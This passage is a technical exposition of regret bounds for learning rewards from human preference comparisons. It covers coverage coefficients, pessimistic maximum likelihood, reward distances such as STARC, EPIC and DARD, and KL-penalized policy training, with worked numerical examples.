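Suppose that 99.9% of the comparisons are between A and B and 0.1% are between A and C. The true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the learned rewards are 2, 1 and 3. The learned reward gives the correct choice probabilities for A–B. On A–C, people choose A with probability 0.881, but the learned reward predicts 0.269, so the excess loss on that pair is 0.829. Averaged over all the data, the excess loss is only about 0.0008. The policy still always answers C, because C has the highest learned reward, and its regret is 2, the highest possible.

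The coverage bound correctly indicates that regret could be high. C makes up 0.05% of the compared responses, so c(π̂) = 2,000, while c(π*) is 2. The bound is therefore 3.1, even though the root-mean-square error is only 0.067. r̂ overrates the chosen response by 3 and scores it 1 above the optimal response, so the actual regret is 2.

r̂ is guaranteed to rank A first if its excess loss is below two thresholds. Scoring C at least as high as A adds at least 0.328 to the loss on each A–C comparison, so if A–C pairs make up a share w of the data, an excess loss below 0.328w keeps C below A. Scoring B at least as high as A adds at least 0.111 on each A–B comparison, so the excess loss must also be below 0.111(1 − w). The last column of the table gives the smaller of the two thresholds.

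| Share of A–C pairs | Excess loss of the reward 2, 1, 3 | Regret must be 0 if the excess loss is below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.055 |
| 10% | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| 1% | 0.0083 | 0.0033 |
| 0.1% | 0.00083 | 0.00033 |
| 0.001% | 0.0000083 | 0.0000033 |

This table can be read in two ways, which lead to conclusions that sound opposed. One way is to hold the row, and so the data distribution, fixed while the loss falls. Below some threshold, the regret is zero. The same holds for any finite number of prompts and responses if the data include every pair of responses to the same prompt. A pair that makes up a share w of the data has an excess loss of at most the total excess loss divided by w. As the total goes to zero, every predicted probability therefore approaches the true one, and so does every predicted reward gap. The policy is optimal once the errors in these gaps are smaller than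 the smallest true reward gap between a best response and a worse one.

If we instead fix the loss at 0.001 and move down the table, the reward 2, 1, 3 is already below that loss at a share of 0.1%, and its regret is maximal. For any positive loss, however small, there is a data distribution under which some learned reward achieves that loss and still leads to the worst policy. This is true even if the distribution must include every pair, because we can give B–C pairs a tiny share.

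Both statements are true because the threshold depends on the data distribution. We therefore can't tell whether the loss is low enough without knowing how rare the relevant comparisons are. With infinitely many responses, even the first statement needs more than full support, because the policy can concentrate on a narrow peak in r̂ that has almost no effect on the loss. Preventing this requires something like a Lipschitz condition, which limits how narrow the peak can be.

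### Four actions and one decisive comparison

A maximum likelihood fit can produce a reward as odd as 2, 1, 3 when the data contain few A–C comparisons, though it wouldn't with many. A thousand comparisons would contain only one A–C pair on average. If there is exactly one, C wins it with probability 0.119, and if C wins, the best fit puts C above A.

Zhu and colleagues formalize this mechanism in their Theorem 3.9, using one prompt, four actions and a linear reward with three features. The true weights are −1, 0.1 and 0.9. The data consist of n − 1 comparisons between the first two actions and one between the second and third. The fitted weights must sum to zero and have Euclidean norm at most 2. The last column of the table gives the fit for large n when the second action wins its comparison with the third.

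| Action | Features | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1, 1, 0 | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| a₂ | 1, 0, 0 | −1 | 1.36 |
| a₃ | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | 0, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The comparisons between a₁ and a₂ determine the second weight accurately, but only one comparison, between a₂ and a₃, depends on the first weight. a₂ wins that comparison with probability 0.269, even though its true reward is 1 lower than that of a₃. If a₂ wins, the likelihood keeps rising as the first weight grows, so the fitted weight reaches the largest value allowed. a₁ and a₂ then look much better than the other actions, and the policy chooses a₁, with a regret of 1.

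For large n, the expected regret is therefore about 0.27. The theorem gives a lower bound of only 0.1 because the proof uses cautious estimates of the probabilities. The theorem is stated for every n above 1, but one step of the printed proof requires n above 500.

The best action, a₄, appears in no comparison, but the data still give an accurate estimate of its lead over a₃, because its features equal the difference between those of a₁ and a₂. The learned reward r̂ therefore has little error on the best policy. All the regret comes from overestimating the reward of the chosen policy, which is why a pessimistic method succeeds on the same problem, with regret that falls in proportion to 1/√n.

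The wrong weight is hard to detect from the loss because it adds only about 0.64/n to the excess loss, or 0.00006 for 10,000 comparisons. As n grows, the excess loss goes to zero but the expected regret does not.

This doesn't contradict the result for a fixed data distribution, because here the distribution changes with n. The decisive pair makes up a share 1/n of the n comparisons, so it appears only once however large n is. If it made up a fixed 1%, 10,000 comparisons would include it 100 times, and a₂ would almost never win the majority. The theorem is best read as meaning that no sample size is safe for every data distribution, not that regret in a given application will stay constant as data accumulate.

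### A limit for every method

Poor coverage of the best policy hurts every method, including pessimistic ones. Theorem 3.10 of Zhu and colleagues considers all problems in which a feature-based coverage coefficient of the best policy, comparable to √c(π*), is at most Λ. For any method of choosing a policy from n comparisons, some problem in this family leads to a regret of at least a constant times

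Λ √(d/n),

where d is the number of features. The theorem requires d above 6, Λ of at least 2, and n of at least a constant times dΛ².

The proof uses d/3 prompts with three responses each. The first response is either better or worse than the second by a small amount Δ, and only a share 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve the first. For each prompt, telling the two cases apart takes about 1/Δ² comparisons that involve the first response. If Δ is around Λ√(d/n), there are too few of these, so any method must guess wrong on a fair share of the prompts and lose Δ on each. Halving the share of comparisons that involve the first response doubles the total number needed for the same regret.

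### A true reward outside the fitted class

So far, the fitted class has included a reward that matches r*. If it doesn't, regret can persist even with perfect coverage and unlimited data. Suppose a short, a medium and a long answer have true rewards of 0, 2 and 1, and the learned reward is a weight times the length, which is 0, 1 or 2. The learned reward then rises with length, falls with length or stays constant, so the medium answer can never be the only one with the highest learned reward. A policy that picks either of the other answers has a regret of at least 1.

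When all three pairs are equally common, the best fit has a positive weight, so the policy picks the long answer. The excess loss stays at 0.14 no matter how many comparisons we collect.

In the setting of Lee and colleagues, the mismatch is a shift for each prompt, and whether it causes regret depends on the loss. They report a problem in which regression on the ratings themselves fails, while regression on rating differences achieves regret of order 1/√N for N ratings, up to logarithmic factors.

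The earlier example with two rated prompts shows how such a failure can arise. The pointwise fit ranked the worse response first, and its policy has a regret of 1 however many times we repeat the same ratings. The pairwise fit has no regret, even though both fits have the same coverage and use the same class of rewards.

### Counting whole trajectories

For sequential tasks, the coverage coefficient has to compare the probabilities of whole trajectories, since people compare trajectories and ε measures the error in their returns. These probabilities shrink quickly with length. Suppose the process has one state and 20 steps, the best policy always takes action a, and the data come from a policy that takes a or b with equal probability at every step. At each step, the best policy is only twice as likely to take a as the policy that generated the data. But the all-a trajectory has probability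 1 under the best policy and 1/2²⁰ under the other, a ratio of about a million. The square root of this ratio, which enters the bound, is 1,024.

Zhan and colleagues state this in general. For any number of steps H and any C of at least 1, there is a task where the largest ratio for single steps is C and the largest ratio for trajectories is C^H. (Their printed proof constructs a case with an infinite trajectory ratio instead, but independent choices as in the example give exactly C^H.)

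It would be much better if we could count steps. Zhan and colleagues prove that in general we can't, even when the return is a sum of rewards for single steps. Only the last two steps matter in their main example. The data contain two kinds of trajectory, a then b and b then a. Consider two possible rewards:

- under the first, each a is worth 1 and each b is worth 0
- under the second, each b is worth 1 and each a is worth 0

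Both observed trajectories have a return of 1 under both rewards, so people choose each one half the time in either case, and no number of comparisons can reveal which reward is the true one. Yet the best policy takes action a twice under the first reward and action b twice under the second. Any policy's regrets under the two rewards add up to 2, so every policy has a regret of at least 1 under at least one of them. If the two trajectories are equally common, each action occurs half the time at each of the two steps, and step coverage is as good as in the previous example.

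A further theorem shows that regret must depend on trajectory coverage in the worst case. If we know only that the trajectory ratio is at most C, then for large N, every method that learns from N comparisons has a regret of at least about √((C − 1)/N) on some problem. The paper's pessimistic algorithm nearly matches this dependence on C and N.

### When counting steps is enough

Ren and Xie obtain guarantees that depend on step coverage, and the two-trajectory example helps to explain how. To produce only a–b and b–a, the data collector must choose the second action based on the first, which the state doesn't record. Ren and Xie assume that all trajectories come from one Markov policy, whose choice depends only on the current state and step. In the one-state task, such a policy chooses independently at each step, so if it produces a–b and b–a, it also produces a–a and b–b. Comparisons with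 these would reveal the true reward.

The one-state task also shows why the exponential growth disappears. Let e_h be the error of the learned reward at step h. Since the choices are independent, errors at different steps can't systematically cancel, and the variance of the error in the return is the sum of the variances of the e_h. Let ε be the standard deviation of the return error in the data and c the largest coverage coefficient of a policy at any single step. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz at each step and again across steps, we find that the learned reward misjudges the policy's lead over the data by at most

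√(Hc) × ε.

With c = 2 and H = 20 this is 6.3ε, compared with 1,024ε from trajectory coverage.

In general the state changes with the agent's actions, and Ren and Xie need more assumptions:

- The return is the sum of the step rewards, each between 0 and 1, and the class of candidate rewards contains the true one.
- The class of value functions can approximately represent the values of policies.
- This class is approximately complete. If we take any function in it as the value of the next step, then adding any candidate reward for the current step gives a function close to one in the class.
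- The algorithm is pessimistic.

When each trajectory comes with a noisy numerical score for its return, their algorithm has a regret of order H²√(C/n) for n trajectories of H steps and a step ratio of C, ignoring logarithmic factors and approximation errors. Doubling the number of steps therefore requires 16 times as many trajectories to keep the same regret. They prove that no method can improve on this dependence on H, even with deterministic transitions and a step ratio of at most 2. One of the two factors of H arises because the algorithm sees a single score for each trajectory instead of a reward for every step.

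The result for comparisons has the same dependence on H and C, apart from the choice-model constants discussed earlier. Those constants can grow exponentially with H, so the result removes the exponential factor due to coverage but not necessarily the one due to near-certain choices.

The additive return is also essential. Ren and Xie show that if a trajectory succeeds only when every step succeeds, any method may need on the order of 2^H trajectories, even with good step coverage. Proofs have this structure, since one invalid step makes the whole proof invalid.

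Measuring coverage by individual steps rather than whole responses helps little for language models that write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state includes all the text so far, so the last state and action determine the entire response. Good coverage of the last step is therefore the same as good coverage of whole responses. Measuring by steps helps when many histories lead to the same state, as when a robot can reach the same position by several routes.

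### When the best action wins clearly

Regret falls faster if the best response always leads by a clear margin. Suppose its true lead over every worse response is at least m, for every prompt. If the policy chooses a worse response that is behind by Δ, r̂ must have misjudged the gap between the two by at least Δ, and Δ is at least m. So Δ is at most the squared gap error divided by m, and averaging over prompts gives

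Regret(π̂) ≤ (mean squared gap error) / m,

where the mean is over pairs of the best and the chosen response. Without a margin, we can only bound the regret by the root-mean-square gap error.

Suppose gaps are at most 1, m is 0.5, and pairs of the best and chosen responses are at most ten times as common under the policy as in the data. An excess loss of 0.001 then limits the regret to 0.20 with the margin and 0.32 without it. Reducing the excess loss a hundredfold, to 0.00001, lowers the bound a hundredfold with the margin, to 0.002, but only tenfold without it, to 0.032.

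Zhan and colleagues prove a result of this kind for sequential tasks where people compare two actions in the same state. They assume people judge an action by the return it leads to if all later actions are optimal. The margin may be soft, meaning close calls are allowed but must be rare. For each action, the probability that the best policy visits a state where that action is worse than the best action by less than α must be at most (α/α₀)^β, for some positive α₀ and β.

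With N comparisons at each step, the regret then falls in proportion to 1/N^(β/(β + 2)), apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent is 1/3 for β = 1, the usual 1/2 for β = 2, and 1 for a strict margin, where β is infinite. Ignoring constants, a regret of 0.01 therefore needs on the order of 10,000 comparisons at each step when β = 2, but only on the order of 100 with a strict margin.

Comparing actions in this way also helps because a single action often changes the optimal return by much less than the full range of returns. Choices are then less likely to be near certain, and the constant from the logistic curve is smaller.

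Their algorithm picks the action with the highest learned value. It doesn't need pessimism because the coverage condition is stronger than before. The data must cover the states and actions of the best policy, and the other action in each pair must range over all available actions. The bound also includes the number of actions as a factor, which is acceptable for a game with ten moves but makes the bound useless if each possible text counts as an action. A margin does not compensate for missing data. In the example with the rare response C, the best response leads by a full unit, but the regret is still 2.

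### Errors that do no harm

The regret bound counts only underrating of the best policy and overrating of the chosen one. For a single prompt, we can say exactly which errors matter. Let y* be the best response and Δ(y) its true lead over y. The learned reward keeps y below y* exactly when

e(y) − e(y*) < Δ(y).

If this holds for every other response, the regret is zero, however large the errors are. The rewards 2, 1 and −1,000 lead to the same policy as 2, 1 and 0, and so do 50, 1 and 0. Underrating bad responses or overrating the best one does no harm if the policy maximises r̂. A terrible response can also be overrated by more than a mediocre one before the policy chooses it, but the error may be large if people rarely compare that response with anything.

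Some errors cancel even though they affect every response. Potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states changes every trajectory's return by the same amount, so the errors it adds to the two terms of the bound cancel. The plain distance between r̂ and r* can still be very large, which is why distances designed to bound regret, such as the STARC metrics, ignore changes of this kind.

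An error in r̂ can even reduce regret when the policy doesn't fully maximise r̂. Suppose the policy gives each response with probability proportional to e^(r̂), as it does under a penalty of a certain strength for departing from a reference policy that makes all responses equally likely. Trained on the true rewards 2, 1 and 0, it answers A 67% of the time and has a regret of 0.42. Trained on 5, 1 and 0, it answers A 98% of the time and has a regret of 0.03, because the second reward overstates how much better A is than the other responses and so makes the policy choose it more often.

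## Distances between reward functions that bound regret

Coverage bounds start from the numerical error r̂ − r*, which can be large even when training on r̂ would do no harm. We would prefer a distance that is small exactly when regret is low, and one exists if we define regret suitably.

### Why numerical distance misleads

We can treat a reward function as a list of numbers, one for each transition, and measure the Euclidean distance between two lists, the square root of the sum of squared differences. If responses A, B and C have true rewards 2, 1 and 0, a reward function that assigns them 200, 100 and 0 is 221 away from the true one but ranks every policy in the same order. Potential shaping can also move a reward function arbitrarily far without changing the order. But a reward function that assigns A, B and C 0.02, 0.01 and 0 is only 0.028 away from one that assigns them 0, 0.01 and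 0.02, and the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

This second pair is consistent with the earlier bound that regret is at most twice the largest error. If the true rewards are 0.02, 0.01 and 0, no policy has a regret above 0.02, but a policy with that regret is the worst one possible. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) therefore divide the loss in true return by the range of true returns, max J − min J.

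They also look beyond the policy that maximises r̂. Suppose training moves from any policy π₁ to any policy π₂ that r̂ rates at least as highly. The worst-case regret is the largest share of the range that such a move can lose:

worst-case regret = max of (J(π₁) − J(π₂)) / (max J − min J), over all π₁ and π₂ with Ĵ(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₁).

If π₁ is the best policy under r* and π₂ the best under r̂, the numerator is the policy regret. The definition also covers training that stops early.

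A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that the worst-case regret is at most U × d(r*, r̂) for all pairs of rewards. It is complete if there is a positive constant L such that the worst-case regret is at least L × d(r*, r̂) for all pairs. The constants may depend on the environment but not on the rewards. If d is sound, a small distance guarantees low regret. If it is also complete, a large distance means that the worst-case regret is high.

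### Removing what doesn't matter

In a given environment, two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, a positive scale factor, and changes that preserve each action's average reward over next states. A STARC (standardised reward comparison) distance removes these differences in two steps and then measures what is left.

The first step replaces each reward with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it by shaping or by changes that keep the averages. One way to do this is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL). We fix any policy, for example one that acts at random, and let V(s) be its expected return from state s under r. The standard form is then

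c(r)(s, a) = E[ r(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) ] − V(s),

which says how much better action a is than the fixed policy's usual behaviour in state s.

In the earlier task with γ = 0.9, the left route has rewards 0 and 10 and the right route has 2 and 5. Under the random policy, V is 10 at the left-hand state, 5 at the right-hand state and (9 + 6.5)/2 = 7.75 at the start. Going left therefore gets 0 + 9 − 7.75 = 1.25 and going right gets 2 + 4.5 − 7.75 = −1.25. The finishing steps get 0 because there is no choice there. The shaped version of this reward had 9 for going left and 0 for finishing there. V at the left-hand state is then 0, so going left again gets 9 + 0 − 7.75 = 1.25, and the two rewards have the same standard form.

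Averaging over S′ removes irrelevant dependence on the next state, such as the dependence in the earlier example of the robot arm releasing a block.

The second step divides the standard form by its size, unless it is zero everywhere, so that scale no longer matters. We then measure the distance between the results. Skalse and colleagues allow any norm (a measure of a vector's size) for the division and any distance that agrees with a norm up to constant factors. In a simple version, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, pick the representative with the smallest Euclidean length, divide by that length, and take half the Euclidean distance, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

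For a single prompt, the representative with the smallest length has mean zero. The rewards 2, 1, 0 become 1, 0, −1, and dividing by their length, √2, gives 0.71, 0, −0.71. The table compares this normalized reward with several learned rewards, and its last two columns give regret as a share of the range.

| Learned reward of A, B, C | Standardised | Distance from 2, 1, 0 | Worst-case regret | Regret of the policy that maximises r̂ |
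|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 100, 0 | 0.71, 0, −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 1, 0 | 0.80, −0.27, −0.53 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2, 1, −1,000 | 0.41, 0.41, −0.82 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.4, 1.5, 0 | 0.37, 0.45, −0.82 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0, −0.71, 0.71 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2 | −0.71, 0, 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Maximising the reward 5, 1, 0 gives an optimal policy, but the worst-case regret for this reward is 0.30. Under this reward, a policy that answers A 20% of the time and C 80% of the time has the same return as one that always answers B. Their true returns are 0.4 and 1, so switching from the second policy to the first loses 0.6 out of a range of 2, or 0.30.

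### Upper and lower bounds

Skalse and colleagues prove that, for finite sets of states and actions, every STARC distance is sound and complete. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. For the three responses, direct calculation shows that the worst-case regret is between one and two times the distance for every r̂.

For the upper bound, suppose the standardised versions of r̂ and r* differ by at most ε on every transition. Each policy's returns under the two then differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). If π₂ has at least as high a return as π₁ under r̂, switching from π₁ to π₂ lowers the standardised true return by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). To convert this bound to the original units, we multiply by the size of c(r*), which is at most a constant times the range of true returns.

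The lower bound follows from a geometric argument. We can describe a policy by how often it makes each transition, with later transitions discounted. Its return is the sum of each transition's frequency times its reward. The frequencies of all possible policies form a solid shape. If two standardised rewards point in different directions, we can move through this shape so that the learned return stays the same while the true return falls, as in the move from B to a mixture of A and C. The fall in true return grows with the angle between the rewards.

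Any two distances that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors, because each is within constant factors of the worst-case regret. In this sense, the STARC distance is unique.

**The constants can be large, however.** Suppose there are 10,000 responses to one prompt, half worth 1 and half worth 0, and r̂ scores them all correctly except for one worthless response, which it scores 2. The policy that maximises r̂ always gives that response, so its regret is as large as possible. But the Euclidean version of the distance is only 0.02, because one error barely changes the direction of a vector with 10,000 entries. U must therefore be at least 50 here. If we instead divide by the largest entry and measure the largest difference, the two rewards are as far apart as possible. Both versions are STARC distances and satisfy the theorems, but only the second is large enough here to be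 a useful warning.

### EPIC and transitions that can't happen

The best-known earlier distance is EPIC, short for "equivalent-policy invariant comparison", which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. EPIC removes potential shaping by replacing r(s, a, s′) with

r(s, a, s′) + E[ γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′) ],

where S, S′ and A are independent random draws of states and actions. If ρ is the correlation between the two resulting rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Correlation ignores scale and added constants. The formula doesn't use the environment's transition probabilities, so the result can apply to environments that nobody has tried yet.

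Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of the policy that is optimal under r̂ is at most

16K ‖r*‖₂ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ).

The coverage constant K must be large enough that, at every time step, neither optimal policy makes any transition more than K times as often as it occurs in the chosen distribution. With 32 states, 4 actions and a uniform distribution over transitions, K = 4,096 is always enough. For γ = 0.95, the bound is about 1.3 million times the product of the reward's size and the distance, so it is informative only when the distance is tiny.

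Poor coverage can also make EPIC distance misleading in practice. In a simulated maze, Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one rarely visited state, where it is higher than at the real goal. When they computed EPIC distance on transitions from random actions, Mirage was 0.017 from the true reward, compared with 0.069 for a reward learned from preferences. But the policy trained on Mirage had a return of −30.4, compared with −5.6 for the policy trained on the learned reward. When the transitions came from a mixture of random and expert behaviour, Mirage's distance from the true reward rose to 0.397.

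Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is neither sound nor complete by their definitions. To see why it isn't sound, suppose the robot arm can either keep hold of its block for a reward of 0 or release it, in which case the block lands in the tray or on the table with equal probability. One reward function gives 101 for the tray and −99 for the table, and another gives 99 and −101. Releasing the block is worth 1 on average under the first and −1 under the second, so the two functions have different optimal policies. EPIC still assigns them a small distance, because their large and similar rewards for the tray and table dominate the correlation. The EPIC regret bound still holds because it depends on the size of the reward, which is large here, and not on the range of returns.

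I would not count this example entirely against EPIC, though.

If the arm moves to the workshop where 90% of blocks land in the tray, releasing is worth 81 under one reward and 79 under the other, so both favor releasing the block. EPIC measures similarity across environments, and these rewards conflict only when the two outcomes nearly cancel out.

The counterexample to completeness holds in every environment. Let one action in one state have a reward of 1 if the agent stays there and 0.1 if it moves to a second state, and let every other transition have a reward of 0. Swapping the 1 and the 0.1 gives a second reward function at a positive EPIC distance from the first. But both reward functions rank policies by how often they take that action in that state, whatever the transition probabilities are.

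Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments. If the reward depends only on states and the next state is random regardless of the agent's actions, all policies are equally good and regret is always zero. A lower bound therefore requires a fixed environment, which STARC assumes.

### A distance that uses the dynamics

EPIC's random draws can pair states that may never follow one another, such as a robot in one room and the same robot across the house a moment later. A learned reward was not trained on such transitions, so its values there are arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore draw the next states from a model of the environment. Their distance, DARD, is still unaffected by potential shaping, but they prove no regret bound for it.

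In a simulated task with a robotic arm, Wulfe and colleagues compared a reward fitted directly to numerical reward labels with one learned from synthetic preferences. The policy trained on the fitted reward had an average return of 82.3, and the policy trained on the preference-based reward had 32.8. With transitions from random actions, EPIC put the preference-based reward slightly closer to the true one (0.165 against 0.182), while DARD correctly put it further away (0.064 against 0.050). The size of a DARD distance is harder to interpret. In a second task, where an agent had to avoid bouncing balls, a preference-based reward had a larger DARD distance, 0.110, but its policy's return was much closer to that of the policy trained on the fitted reward (10.8 against 12.0). They also warn that DARD is sensitive to noise where neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards.

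DARD can still depend on rewards for impossible transitions, because one term in its formula uses the reward for moving from a successor of s to a successor of s′, and that move may be impossible. Skalse and colleagues use this in a counterexample where the agent cycles through three states in a fixed order, whatever it does. Two reward functions are zero on all possible transitions and differ only on impossible ones. All policies are equally good under both reward functions, but the DARD distance between the two functions is positive.

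### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. For each pair, they trained an optimal policy on each reward, measured its regret under the other as a share of the range, and averaged the two. The table shows how strongly each distance correlated with this average regret when they used the Euclidean norm throughout.

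| What the first step removes | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.618 |
| Shaping, by EPIC's formula | 0.778 |
| Shaping, by DARD's formula | 0.782 |
| Shaping and irrelevant dependence on the next state, by VAL | 0.856 |

Replacing Euclidean lengths with sums of absolute values raised VAL's correlation to 0.873. Using the largest entry lowered it to 0.756, even though that version gives the better warning in the example with 10,000 responses. Without the division by size, VAL's correlation was at most 0.171. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a distance that weights transitions by their probability. That distance removes only shaping, so it isn't a STARC distance.

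These results only partly support the theory, because the experiment measured the regret of optimal policies rather than the worst case over all pairs, and small random environments may not resemble real tasks.

### What the distance can't tell us

To compute the distance from r̂ to r*, we need r*, which we don't have when we learn from people. The distance is therefore mainly useful in proofs and in benchmarks with a known reward. For cases where the true reward is hard to evaluate, Gleave and colleagues suggest a partial workaround, which is to compare r̂ with a proxy. If the proxy is within 0.05 of r* and r̂ is within 0.03 of the proxy, then r̂ is within 0.08 of r*, by the triangle inequality. We still need to establish the bound on the distance from the proxy to r*.

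A STARC distance also depends on the environment's dynamics. VAL can be estimated from sampled transitions without knowing the transition probabilities, but the samples must come from the environment where the policy will act. Sampling also introduces error. In a simulated arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 2, between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the correct distance is 0. The estimated distance was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward, so the order was right.

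The distance covers all pairs of policies, so it can be too strict for someone who needs only one good policy. For example, the reward 2, 1, −1,000 is 0.26 away from the true one, mostly because it exaggerates how bad C is, yet a policy that maximises it has no regret.

A low preference loss makes the distance small only if the data cover the responses well. Suppose all three pairs are equally common and all true and learned gaps lie between −2 and 2. An excess loss of 0.001 then limits the root-mean-square gap error to 0.14. If we shift both rewards to have mean zero, their difference has length at most 0.14, while the true reward has length 1.41. The angle between them is therefore below 6 degrees and the distance is at most 0.05. But in the earlier example, where only 0.1% of the comparisons involve C, the reward 2, 1, 3 has an even lower excess loss, yet its distance from the true reward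 is 0.87 because the distance gives C the same weight as A and B, however rarely people compare it.

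## Keeping the policy close to the data

The rare response C caused high regret because nothing stopped the trained policy from choosing it. If we keep the policy close to the data, we can remove c(π̂), the coverage coefficient of the trained policy, from the regret bound ε(√c(π*) + √c(π̂)), where ε is the root-mean-square error of r̂ on the data. The data then have to cover only one good policy, instead of every policy that training might produce.

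### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Suppose we have a cautious estimate J_low(π) that never exceeds the true expected return J(π), and let π̂ be the policy that maximises it. We can split the regret as before:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − J_low(π*)] + [J_low(π*) − J_low(π̂)] + [J_low(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is again never positive. The last bracket, the amount by which we overestimate the chosen policy's value, is now never positive either, because J_low never overestimates. Only the first bracket, the amount by which J_low underestimates the best policy's value, can be positive.

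Zhu and colleagues construct such an estimate for linear rewards in four steps:

1. Fit the weights θ̂ by maximum likelihood, and compute the matrix Σ from the feature differences of the compared pairs.
2. Keep every θ for which ‖θ̂ − θ‖_(Σ+λI) is at most κ, where κ is the right-hand side of their Lemma 3.1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights θ* are in this set.
3. For each policy π, average the features of its responses over prompts to get φ̄(π). Then find the lowest value of θ · (φ̄(π) − v) over the set, where v is a fixed vector. Ignoring the limit on the length of θ, this value is J_low(π) = θ̂ · (φ̄(π) − v) − κ ‖(Σ+λI)^(−1/2)(φ̄(π) − v)‖.
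4. Choose the policy with the highest J_low.

The deduction in step 3 is large when the policy's features differ from v in a direction in which few compared pairs differ. Their Theorem 3.2 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most a constant times

κ ‖(Σ+λI)^(−1/2)(φ̄(π*) − v)‖.

This is because J_low underestimates the value of π* by at most twice this amount, with one share from possible error in θ̂ and the other from the deduction. The chosen policy doesn't appear in the bound.

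Suppose again that only one of a thousand comparisons is between A and C and that C wins it, so maximum likelihood ranks C highest. The other 999 are between A and B, and A wins 730 of them. A pessimist compares the options by their lowest plausible rewards. A's reward plausibly exceeds B's by between about 0.86 and 1.14. It could exceed C's by as much as 2.94, since C would still win one comparison in twenty at that gap. Measured relative to A, the lowest plausible rewards are 0 for A, −1.14 for B and −2.94 for C, so the pessimist chooses A.

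The choice of v matters. If we measure from C instead, C is worth 0, while A and B could be far below it, because one lost comparison hardly limits how bad A might be. The pessimist would then choose C, with a regret of 2. The theorem still holds, but the bound is useless because the data barely constrain the difference between A and C. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

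The same guarantee holds if we replace π* with any other policy on both sides. If the best response never occurs in the data, the method still does nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover.

This analysis assumes that the reward is linear in known features. When the reward is a neural network, we can't easily compute the set of plausible rewards, let alone minimise over it for every policy. Zhu and colleagues suggest heuristic substitutes, including the penalty used in InstructGPT's training for moving away from the original policy. They regard their analysis as a rationale for such penalties. How well InstructGPT's penalty works as a substitute depends on its form.

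### The KL penalty

The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy π_ref, typically the model before this stage of training. Training maximises

E_π[r̂(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[ log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) ].

Here β is the strength of the penalty, not the sensitivity of people's choices. The best policy has a simple form,

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r̂(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

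where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. To check this, substitute the definition of π_β into the objective. It becomes the average of β log Z(x), which doesn't depend on π, minus β KL(π‖π_β), which is zero only if π = π_β.

Suppose that A, B and C have true rewards 2, 1 and 0 and learned rewards 2, 1 and 3, and that the reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.4995, 0.4995 and 0.001.

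| β | Probability of C | Expected learned reward | Expected true reward | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.74 | 1.72 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 2.2% | 1.95 | 1.88 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 23% | 2.22 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2.98 | 0.04 | 6.66 |

As the penalty weakens, the learned reward keeps rising, while the true reward rises and then collapses. With a moderate penalty, the policy improves on the reference despite the large error in r̂, because it learns the correct preference for A over B before it reaches C.

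C overtakes A at β = 1/log(0.4995/0.001) ≈ 0.16. If C were ten times rarer, it would overtake A at β ≈ 0.12. The KL penalty therefore gives only slightly more protection against the rarer response, although the data would contain a tenth as much information about it.

### What a KL limit leaves open

The KL divergence is an average of the logarithm of π/π_ref, so a policy can make a few responses far more likely without increasing the divergence much. Suppose a policy gives some response 10% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference. If the reference gives that response once in a million times, the KL divergence is 1.06 and √c(π) is 100. If the reference gives it once in a trillion times, the divergence rises only to 2.44, but √c(π) rises to 100,000. The error bound for a policy is ε√c(π), so a KL limit of 2.5 would allow both policies but guarantee almost nothing about the second.

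Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) give the general form of this problem in *The Importance of Online Data*. Even if KL(π‖π_ref) is at most k, the ratio π/π_ref at a response y can be as large as about e^(k/π(y|x)). They conjecture that coverage of the best policy alone isn't enough for a meaningful guarantee when training with a KL penalty.

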